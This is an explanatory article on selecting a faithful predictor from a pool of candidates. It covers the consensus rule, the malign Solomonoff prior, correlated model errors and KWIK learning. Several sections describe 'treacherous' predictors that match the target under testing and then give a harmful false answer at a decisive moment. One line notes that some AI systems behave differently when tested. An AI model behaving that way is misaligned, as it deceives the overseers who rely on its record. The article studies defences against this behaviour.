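# Finding a faithful predictor among many candidates, and what it costs

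## Why a good test record does not show that a predictor is faithful

A predictor is a program or trained model that answers each question a user asks, or gives probabilities over the possible answers. Weather models, spam filters and language models are all predictors. The target is whatever the predictor has to get right, such as tomorrow's rainfall or what a particular person would reply. Researchers call it imitation learning when a system learns to copy a person, and they call that person the demonstrator.

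Developers usually judge a predictor by its record on questions whose answers they already have. A good record is weak evidence of how the predictor will answer questions of a different kind, which matters when a single false answer could do great harm. Some methods therefore keep many predictors instead of one, compare their answers, obtain the true answer where they disagree, and discard the predictors that got it wrong. The idea comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program picks the questions that a human will answer. Since 2016, researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend, have studied it as a protection against predictors that fail rarely but badly.

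### How training selects a predictor

Training is a search. The developer fixes a large space of possible programs, such as all the parameter settings of a neural network, and a score for how well a program fits past data. A common score is log loss, which is −log₂ p bits when the program gave probability p to the true answer. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and zero for 1. The search moves toward programs with a low total loss and returns one of them.

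This procedure uses only questions in the data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells an old parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well that its builders grew suspicious. They found that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting by brightness. Sorting by tank type and sorting by brightness fit all the photographs equally well. Only a photograph of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day or an American tank on a sunny day could have distinguished the two rules, and the data contained neither.

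When the questions are yes-or-no, any record on the tested ones is compatible with 2ᵏ ways of answering k untested ones. Twenty untested questions therefore allow more than a million rival rules.

### Two candidates with the same record

Suppose a hospital wants a program that imitates its senior pharmacist, who answers "safe" or "unsafe" to each prescription. Training has produced two candidates, A and B, and both gave the pharmacist's answer on each of 1,000 past prescriptions. The next prescription combines two drugs that never occurred together in the data. A answers "unsafe", as the pharmacist would, and B answers "safe".

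By Bayes' rule, the first 1,000 answers do not help in choosing between A and B. Each candidate starts with a prior weight, its share of belief before the data. Its posterior weight is the prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed answers, rescaled so that the weights of all candidates sum to 1. A and B both gave probability 1 to all 1,000 answers, so if they began at 0.4 and 0.6, they are still at 0.4 and 0.6. Another million prescriptions of the same kind would not change these weights.

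If a wrong "safe" costs the hospital $1,000,000, choosing a candidate by coin toss has an expected loss of $500,000. A call to the pharmacist costs $20 and also rules out B, whose posterior weight falls to 0 because it gave the true answer probability 0.

If a predictor answers all 1,000 test questions correctly, and later questions come independently from the same source, its error rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a system that answers 100,000 questions a day could still make 300 errors a day within that bound, and the errors need not fall at random. Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that even a guaranteed very low error rate leaves room for an error at a very important moment. Jessica Taylor argues more generally in *Reliable prediction* (2016) that most of statistical learning theory gives bounds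 too weak for cases where new data may differ from old and one mistake can be catastrophic.

A faithful predictor is a candidate that predicts the target correctly on every question, including those where an error would do great harm. An unfaithful predictor predicts well when tested but gives a false, harmful answer on some other question. (Other writers call the first honest, intended or true, and the second malign, treacherous or deceptive.) Both definitions depend only on the predictor's answers, so the brightness rule would count as unfaithful if soldiers used it to aim, even though it contains no plan. A program that worked out when a false answer would benefit it, and answered well until then, would also count. Evidence that some AI systems behave differently when tested makes such a program more plausible.

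### Why preferring simple programs may not help

Choosing the simplest program that fits the data may not give a faithful predictor, since "sort by brightness" is probably simpler than "sort by tank type". It might still exclude a program with a hidden harmful answer, if such a program must be more complicated than the same program without that answer.

A simplicity prior quantifies this preference by giving shorter programs more weight. In the best-known version, the Solomonoff prior, a program of ℓ bits gets weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much. The probability of a string of symbols is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011.

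Nobody can run this procedure in full, because the Solomonoff prior is not computable. Its weights also depend on which universal Turing machine (roughly, which programming language) one uses to measure length. Defenders reply that computable approximations exist and that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies are in tension. The Solomonoff prior is still the purest form of the advice to prefer simple explanations, so a flaw in it is a reason to worry about the advice.

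Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior has such a flaw, calling it "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the steps. Several kinds of program could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours. A program that runs a universe from simple laws can be shorter than one that describes a single room in detail, and it then gets more weight, because the prior weights programs by length and ignores running time.

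Simple laws may also produce reasoning beings with goals. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify such a universe, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few short rules. He estimates that the observations that single out an important decision made with the Solomonoff prior would take at least a million bytes. By these estimates, the reasoning beings add little to the length of a program that fits the observations. If they realised that people elsewhere were relying on such a prior, they would have a motive to make their program's output match those people's data, which keeps the program's weight high, and then to falsify the output at a decision they cared about. An outside observer would see a perfect record up to that decision.

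Xu argues that the switch from true to false answers need not make the program longer, because the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the switch arises from what the inhabitants decide. Demski adds a reason closer to ordinary machine learning. If the target includes people with goals, a good predictor must already describe goals and planning, so a program that plans for itself may need few extra bits. It may also be possible to make any program treacherous by inserting a short piece of code. A 20-bit insertion would give the altered program about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio would hold for as long as the two gave the same answers.

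The main reply is that the prior gives the right answer. If the evidence favours the hypothesis that we live in a simulation whose operators will interfere, the danger is real and we should expect interference. Cole Wyeth long held this view and partly gave it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He writes that Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. It therefore assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a sensor near an intelligent being rather than from the inside of a star. The hypothesis that simulators care only about decision makers would explain the sensor's location with little added complexity.

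Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe has to be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have plenty of computing power to spare. The simulators' hypothesis also loses weight over time.

That assessment seems fair, since the argument's quantities are guesses and its subject is an idealised procedure. But the wider worry, that a search may return an unfaithful predictor, doesn't depend on those details. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), argues that the part about Solomonoff induction matters little, and the argument in Demski's prospectus doesn't need other universes. A rich space of programs contains some unfaithful ones, and some of those have very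 good scores. A powerful search returns programs with very good scores, so it may return an unfaithful one. To rule this out, someone would have to show that unfaithful programs are always longer than faithful ones, and Demski knows of no way to do that. The malign-prior argument adds a reason to expect errors where they do the most harm, which is why people in this area look for guarantees that cover the worst case rather than the average case.

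### The problem as Christiano posed it

Christiano made this worry precise in a blog post that Taylor and colleagues date to January 3, 2016. The post also appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, as *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. He imagines a powerful predictor whose inner workings nobody can read. Each day it predicts how a human would answer 100,000 questions, and the human has time to answer only one of them herself. A single unacceptable prediction makes the day a bad one. He assumes that some acceptable prediction algorithm exists, and that over any sequence of data the predictor's total log loss exceeds that algorithm's by at most 10 bits. The predictor's errors may be adversarial. He asks which question the human should answer each day to keep the number of bad days small.

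Picking questions at random can lead to 1,000,000 bad days. On a barely bad day, the predictor loses about one bit more than the acceptable algorithm, spread over 100,000 questions, so a random question reveals on average 1/100,000 of a bit. At that rate, it takes 1,000,000 bad days to use up the allowance of 10 bits. Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days (2¹⁰ is 1,024). His hard case is a set of equally probable models, each of which makes one prediction that the others don't.

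He also noted that 1,000 is achievable if the predictor works from an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them are good. The method is to ask the human, each day, the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. The open part of his problem concerned a single opaque predictor. Without the list, it is hard to tell whether the predictor answered a question badly or whether even the acceptable algorithm would have found that question hard.

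People now usually repeat a simplified version of the problem from Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. One of n predictors is good, the rest may be "arbitrarily evil", and nobody knows which is which. The task is to imitate a human almost as well as the good predictor does. Taylor also proposed a question-by-question scheme for this version. Her version takes the list of predictors as given and leaves open where it comes from, which removes the difficulty Christiano cared about most. The candidate pool is the set of predictors that a method searches, and N is its size.

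### Weights on the faithful and the unfaithful

How hard the problem is depends on how much initial belief, or prior weight, goes to faithful and unfaithful predictors. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave the usual notation in a comment on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In it, δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the faithful predictor, and ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of the unfaithful ones.

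In a pool of 1,000 candidates, the faithful one might have prior weight 0.002, the unfaithful ones 0.1 together, and the merely poor predictors the remaining 0.898. Ordinary testing eliminates all the poor ones, and every remaining candidate has a perfect record. The faithful candidate now has posterior weight 0.002/0.102, or about 2 percent, and the unfaithful ones have about 98 percent, so a survivor drawn at random according to these weights would almost certainly be unfaithful. Testing has multiplied both weights by almost ten but left the ratio between them at 50 to 1.

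These figures are invented for illustration. Kosoy concedes that δ and ε are not easy to determine for a real system, and researchers disagree about how large ε/δ might be.

### The steps and what they require

Since ordinary tests do not move that ratio, the method looks for the questions that do. Demski calls it the consensus algorithm. In order, the steps are:

1. Build a pool. Demski's examples are the 100 hypotheses with the greatest weight, every hypothesis above a weight of 0.01 percent, or the results of 100 training runs with different starting points and settings.
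2. Compare. Put each new question to every candidate still in the pool.
3. Query. Where the candidates disagree, obtain the true answer from the target or from the world, at some cost.
4. Discard. Remove the candidates that were wrong.
5. Act or abstain. Where the retained candidates agree, give their answer. Where they disagree and no true answer is available, give none.

The last step relies on the consensus rule, under which the system answers only when the retained candidates agree, and otherwise queries or abstains. As long as a faithful candidate remains in the pool, any unanimous answer is also that candidate's answer, and so is correct. An unfaithful candidate can only give the same answer or break the agreement. In the hospital, B can no longer get a dangerous prescription approved, and can at most trigger a call to the pharmacist.

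This reasoning has three requirements. The first is that the pool contains a faithful candidate, an assumption known as realizability. If it contains none, all the candidates may agree on the same false answer without the error being detected.

Somebody must also be able to supply the true answer to a disputed question soon enough and without too much expense. The pharmacist can do this for a prescription. But if the question is whether a new drug causes harm after twenty years, nobody will know the answer until long after the decision is made.

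The last requirement is that abstaining be safe. Kosoy assumes that asking the user instead of predicting never makes safe behaviour unsafe, though she says this assumption should be questioned. Taylor's post raises the same difficulty, that the predictors might disagree when we would much prefer the system not to pause. A prescription can usually wait an hour for the pharmacist, but a program steering a car at motorway speed has to act within a second.

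## Building a pool that contains a faithful predictor

The consensus rule protects the hospital only if some candidate in the pool would answer as the pharmacist does on every prescription. A developer can look for one by listing programs from shortest to longest, by repeating one training process with small changes, by training models to disagree with each other, or by collecting models from other developers. The number of candidates matters less than whether they fail for the same reasons.

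### The chance that the pool contains one

Nobody knows how likely a training run is to yield a faithful predictor in a real system. If the probability is 0.05 for each run, independently of the others, then all N runs fail with probability 0.95ᴺ, and the pool contains at least one faithful predictor with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. That is 0.64 for 20 runs and about 0.994 for 100. If the probability per run is only 0.001, 100 runs give 0.095, and it takes about 4,600 runs to reach 0.99.

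Now suppose that, with probability 0.3, something common to all the runs makes every one of them unfaithful. The sunny photographs in the tank story were a cause of this kind. A hundred runs then contain a faithful predictor with probability 0.7 × 0.994, or about 0.696, and adding more runs can't raise that probability above 0.7.

The developer also can't learn from more runs whether the shared cause is present. A hundred runs on the same data give only one observation of it, however well they score. To estimate the 0.3, the developer would have to repeat the whole procedure on many different problems where somebody already knows the answers outside the training data, and count how often all the runs failed together.

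A shared cause may also make success less likely without ruling it out. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for language models that err on the same questions. Each model gets a score Z = √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·ξ, where U is shared by all models, ξ is specific to each model, and both are standard normal. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores.

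The same formula can describe training runs. Suppose a run is faithful when its score exceeds 1.645, which happens with probability 0.05. If ρ is 0, 100 runs contain a faithful predictor with probability 0.994, as before. If ρ is 0.5, the probability for 100 runs is about 0.56, and increasing the number to 1,000 raises it only to about 0.81. Extra runs still help because random variation specific to one run can make up for a bad common factor.

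### Listing programs by length

A developer who could list every program up to some length would not have to worry about diversity, assuming some program on the list reproduces the target's answers. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggests a version of the simplicity prior that a computer could in principle run, because it counts only programs that stay within a fixed compute limit. The pool then contains a faithful predictor if at least one such predictor is short enough and fast enough to be included.

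Cohen argues that this condition is easier to satisfy in imitation learning than in predicting the whole world, because a complete model of the world would have to include the computer that runs it. A model of the pharmacist doesn't have to, so the computer can be bigger than the person it imitates.

The problem is that the list can be extremely long. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and more strings of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. One participant in the same discussion thought that the correct model of a person probably had a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which corresponds to a program of 100 trillion bits. Kosoy's proposal discards every candidate whose prior weight is below δ. Because the weights sum to at most 1, at most 1/δ candidates remain. That limit is 500 when δ is 0.002, but if δ is small enough to keep a program of 100 trillion bits, the limit is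 a number with about 30 trillion digits.

A large initial record of the target's behaviour makes the problem smaller. Each bit by which the faithful program out-predicts a rival doubles its weight relative to that rival. Cohen expects the early observations to remove rivals quickly. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the programs that outweigh the true one to have predicted something else. But an unfaithful program that has matched the target so far stays on the list, and somebody has to run all these programs to learn what they predict.

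Kosoy doubts that a practical algorithm would need the full list, since it only has to avoid missing the true program. She suggests that if a search finds a program that discovers another program, the search has in a sense found both, but she did not know how to prove such a principle. Without that principle, a developer would need an upper limit on the length of a faithful program and enough computing power to search up to that limit. For a human target, neither is close to being available.

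### Repeating the training

A realistic pool would consist of neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train them, starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps that improve the fit to the data. The developer can repeat the training with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), different data, or a different architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts). This assumes that training produces a faithful predictor reasonably often, and that these variations are large enough to reach one.

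In the discussion of Cohen's post, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested thinking of gradient descent as returning the single candidate with the greatest posterior weight under a preference for simple programs. Cohen's method needs the N most probable candidates, and Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to get them from such a process. Kosoy replied that random starting points might give something close to those N candidates, as might simulated annealing, which adds random changes to the search and gradually makes them smaller. Elsewhere in the discussion, she proposed evolving a population of networks and checking how well they agree, and she accepted that this would have no formal guarantee.

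Hubinger agreed that this was progress, but he cited strong evidence that models from the same basic training process behave alike. His argument uses the standard split of a predictor's expected error into bias, which every run shares, and variance, which changes from run to run. Large networks tend to have low variance, and Hubinger expected it to fall further as they grow. Changing the seed changes only the part of the error that comes from variance, so if the process favours an unfaithful predictor, it will probably favour one at every seed.

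He also argued that gradient descent is a local search, which moves from one network to a similar one and returns whichever good network is easiest to find. Cohen doubted that such a narrow search could reach human-level intelligence, because people routinely consider several hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them. Hubinger thought that gradient descent could still find a network that does this internally. But then the rival hypotheses would be inside one network, where the consensus rule cannot compare them. Cohen conceded to another participant that an ensemble of neural networks (a set of networks whose answers are combined) may have correlated errors. He claimed to have a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

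Two years after that exchange, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They studied reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Developers use the predicted scores to improve language models. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular task. The team pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each network saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every network five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

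On familiar data, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

The team also used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summaries beat those of the original language model. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 90 percent. Averaging five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave 87.3 percent, and using a single reward model gave 85.3 percent on average. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced less than half the gain that came from varying the pretraining seed.

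Some errors remained even in the more diverse ensemble. When the team trained a chatbot to score well with it, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50 percent. Lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, so the data gave little reason to favour them. Summaries doubled in length, while language models trained for factual accuracy began to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the reward models in the ensemble scored these habits highly, and so erred in the same direction far from the training data.

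In these results, models trained with new seeds give different answers on unfamiliar questions, as Kosoy hoped, and repeating all of training produces more variety than repeating only the end. But some unfaithful behaviour appears at every seed, as Hubinger feared, and predictors that differ only by seed would agree on it without triggering a query.

More recently, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how errors correlate between language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation between their errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. The average between different models was 0.24. The correlation between seeds is only mildly reassuring, even though it is well below 1, because the dangerous errors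 are those that all the candidates share. Small models also make many haphazard errors, which lower the correlation but which any pool would catch.

A developer could test whether a set of runs is diverse enough by planting a shortcut like the sunny photographs in the training data and counting how many runs learn the intended rule instead. If none of 20 runs does, the probability that any given run learns the intended rule is below about 0.14, with 95 percent confidence. The result would hold for that shortcut, but the developer would have to guess how far it applies to shortcuts nobody has noticed.

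### Training candidates to disagree

Repeated runs differ by accident, but a developer can also reward them for differing. DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, did this using unlabelled questions, for which the developer has no answers. Both methods require all the candidates to answer the training questions correctly and penalize them for giving the same answers to the unlabelled ones.

Suppose one candidate answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p and another with probability q. They disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), and a natural penalty is −log₂ of that number. If both put 0.9 on "yes", they disagree with probability 0.18 and the penalty is about 2.5 bits. If one puts 0.9 on "yes" and the other 0.1, they disagree with probability 0.82 and the penalty drops to about 0.3 bits.

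In the tank story, the unlabelled questions could be new photographs taken in all kinds of weather. If one network sorts by brightness, the penalty pushes the other toward a different rule that fits the training photographs. That rule could be to sort by tank type, or by the kind of road in the background. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes D-BAT's experimental finding that this added diversity can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. DivDis then uses a few true answers to choose between the candidates, a step similar to the consensus algorithm's query step.

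This approach assumes that the unlabelled questions resemble those where an error would do harm. If tanks and weather are paired the same way in every photograph the army can collect, the networks can disagree only about noise.

Later methods have mostly used disagreement to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) saves computation by putting several output layers, called heads, on one shared network instead of using separate models. Training gives each head a different bias on the unlabelled data, and the method treats an input as an outlier if the heads disagree about it. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to remote-sensing images. It blurs each training image with probability 0.3, trains all the heads to classify the clear images correctly, and rewards them for differing on the blurred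 ones.

Under the consensus rule, such disagreement would usefully make the system abstain on strange inputs, but it is weaker evidence that one of the heads is faithful. Heads that learned to differ on blurred images may still agree on a sharp image of something new. They also share most of their parameters, so they can share a fault.

Methods that reward models for disagreeing optimise a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because that number changes in jumps and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* argues that existing substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that even optimising them perfectly may not maximise disagreement. So if two models still agree after this training, the data may leave room for only one answer, or training with the substitute may have failed to find another.

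Kosoy suggested a variant that doesn't depend on collecting the right unlabelled questions. For each prediction, the developer trains a second model that must give the opposite answer, and compares how long the two models took to train or how large their parameters are. In the hospital example, the second model would match the pharmacist on the 1,000 past prescriptions but label the new combination "safe". If that model is almost as easy to train as the original, the past prescriptions don't determine the answer, and someone should ask the pharmacist. A large network can probably fit the opposite answer in nearly every case, so the method depends on how well ease of training indicates plausibility. It also needs a new training run for every question.

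### Taking models from different developers

Models from separate companies may not be independent candidates. Different engineers trained them on different data, but much of that data comes from the same internet, and the companies use similar methods. Researchers have measured in several ways how often such models err together. They counted ordinary errors on test questions, so their results are indirect evidence about the rarer and more harmful errors of an unfaithful predictor.

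*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3 percent and 12.7 percent.

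One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and in 99.87 percent of those cases they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer who put both into a pool would have gained little from the second.

On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while each extra standard deviation of accuracy in one model raised it by about 5.5. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared architecture 7.6, and a standard deviation of accuracy only about 1.4. Agreement was higher still when both models were accurate.

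Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with CAPA, a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is 0 when the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 when they always agree. If two independent models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.04/3, so c_exp is about 0.653. Two models with those accuracies that agree on 80 percent of the questions therefore have a CAPA of about 0.42.

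Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to increase diversity.

More recent studies express correlation as an equivalent number of independent models. If n models have an average error correlation of r, their average error rate is about as informative as that of n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent models. Hossain and colleagues apply this formula to judges that include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to models that decide how one sentence bears on another. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a related formula for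 models that answer questions about images.

| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 developers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models from 8 families | 0.67 within a family, 0.53 across | 2.9 |

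With a correlation of 0.56, averaging even an unlimited number of such models would be only as informative as averaging 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent ones. This equivalent number doesn't give the probability that a pool contains a faithful predictor, but it is a reason not to put a large N into 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for question difficulty changed little. Fine-tuning three small models on preferences slightly lowered their correlation, so preference training alone probably doesn't explain the similarity. The cause remains unknown.

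Forecasting is another test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors have an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and their errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

So a model's company or family name is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of another model's. In a small experiment on fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more similar errors between a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which belong to different families, than between two Qwen models of different sizes. A developer who wants independent candidates has to measure their errors on questions with known answers.

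The consensus rule fails when all the candidates give the same false answer, and Kohli's data allow an estimate of how often that happens. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 percent of those, so a system using the rule would have queried 681 items and given 29 false answers without a query. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers. On another 22 items all nine models were wrong but did not agree, so the system would have made a query. The true answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rate on clear-cut questions may be lower.

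A developer could try to choose models that correlate weakly with the rest of the pool. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy among the forecasting models but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its errors were the least like the others'. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8.

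This helps an average more than it helps the consensus rule. The small models differ largely because they are worse, and a candidate that often errs will soon fail a test and leave the pool. Until then, it triggers many queries, and some may expose an error that the stronger models share. But a small model is unlikely to be right on every question.

A pool of models can contain a right answer to almost every question without containing a faithful predictor. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of its benchmark questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A system that queried whenever the models disagreed would have done much better than the vote, since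 all 15 could agree on a wrong answer for at most 1.6 percent of the questions. But even the best model was wrong on almost a tenth of the questions, so a system that also discarded each candidate at its first error, and queried often enough to find those errors, would discard all 15.

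## Comparing answers, querying the truth and discarding candidates

Even if a pool contains a faithful predictor, nobody knows at the start which candidate it is. The system needs a rule for turning many answers into one and for deciding when to ask the pharmacist instead. With the same pool, a majority vote can give ten wrong answers without warning, and the consensus rule can ask the pharmacist more than a thousand questions. A rule by Kosoy needs at most 25 questions but relies on stronger assumptions.

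Those numbers come from an example in which the hospital's pool has 1,024 candidates of equal weight, and each answers "safe" or "unsafe" to every prescription. One candidate is faithful, sixteen are unfaithful, and the remaining 1,007 are honest but mistaken. The mistaken candidates get some ordinary prescriptions wrong, but never one where the error would do great harm. The pharmacist always gives the same answer to the same question. A target that answers partly at random needs different rules and more queries. In Kosoy's notation, δ is 1/1,024 and ε is 16/1,024, or 1/64.

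### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to give whichever answer most of the remaining candidates give, and to discard every candidate that turns out to be wrong. Starting from 1,024 candidates, this rule makes at most ten mistakes. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the pool is discarded, so the first mistake leaves at most 512 candidates, the second at most 256, and the tenth only one. The faithful predictor is never discarded, so it must be that last candidate, and an eleventh mistake is impossible. For a pool of N equal candidates, the limit is log₂ N mistakes.

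Relying on one candidate at a time is much worse. A hospital that used its top candidate until that candidate erred, then moved on to the next, could make 1,023 mistakes. Cohen noted in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the errors of a full Bayesian mixture grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, while those of the single most probable candidate can grow in proportion to 1/δ.

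With a majority vote, nobody can tell which answers are wrong, and up to four of the wrong ones could be harmful. Suppose that ordinary errors have removed all 1,007 mistaken candidates, leaving 16 unfaithful ones and the faithful one. Nine unfaithful candidates can win a harmful vote by nine to eight and then be removed. The rest can produce three more harmful answers, in votes of four to four, two to two and one to one, if the ties are broken in their favor. The rule also requires somebody to eventually find out the truth about every answer, because an unnoticed error removes no candidates.

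### The consensus rule

The consensus rule makes no mistakes because the faithful predictor is always among the candidates that agree. The system queries the truth only when candidates disagree, so each query removes at least one wrong candidate. At most 1,023 candidates can be removed, so the system makes at most 1,023 queries, or N − 1 in general. At $20 each, these cost at most $20,460, far less than the $1,000,000 that one wrong "safe" costs the hospital.

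How close the number of queries comes to 1,023 depends on how often the candidates err. Suppose the 1,023 imperfect candidates err independently of one another. If each has a probability of 1/2 of getting a new prescription wrong, the expected number of queries is about 10, because each query removes about half of the remaining imperfect candidates. With an error probability of 1 percent, the expected number is about 290. With an error probability of one in a million, it is almost 1,023, because two candidates hardly ever err on the same prescription, so nearly every query removes only one. A pool of very good candidates therefore needs more queries in total than a pool of poor ones, but those queries are spread over millions of prescriptions.

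The rule does not have to identify the faithful predictor. If the last 40 candidates agree on every prescription that ever reaches the hospital, the queries stop with all 40 still in the pool, even though some may be unfaithful.

### Learners that know what they know

Learning theorists studied this rule before anyone proposed it for AI alignment. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a type of learning called KWIK. An adversary picks the true function from a set that the learner knows, then picks the questions one at a time. The learner must either answer within a fixed tolerance of the truth or say "I don't know", and it sees the truth only in the second case. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be bounded.

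Because an adversary picks the questions, the limits hold for any sequence of questions, including one that depends on the learner's earlier answers. This is useful for a deployed system, since its answers can affect later questions. For example, approving one drug for a patient changes which prescriptions come next.

Li and colleagues use a route-finding task to show the harm that guessing can do. An agent travels repeatedly across a small network, and the cost of each link depends on three unknown numbers. The cheapest route costs 12. On its first trip, the agent takes a route that costs 13. It then fits plausible values to its observations and estimates that the cheapest route costs 14, so it keeps taking the route that costs 13 forever. A KWIK learner detects that its observations don't determine the cost of one link, tries that link, and finds the cheapest route on its second trip.

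Their enumeration algorithm is the consensus rule, and they prove the limit of N − 1 in the same way. One of their examples is a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who relied on memory alone might have to ask about every one. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. Each time the owner says "I don't know", the answer rules out at least one of them, so the owner has to ask at most 89 times.

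A learner may need only a few queries even when there are infinitely many possible rules. If the answer is a weighted sum of d known quantities with unknown weights, and there is no noise, d queries are enough, because the learner can work out any later answer as a combination of the earlier ones. But Taylor's *Reliable prediction* notes that it is hard to prove a KWIK guarantee for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

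The candidates may sometimes abstain by answering "I don't know". Li and colleagues query the truth whenever any candidate abstains or any two disagree. Each query either uses up one of some candidate's permitted abstentions or removes a candidate. With three candidates that each abstain at most 20 times, there are at most 3 × 20 + 2 = 62 queries.

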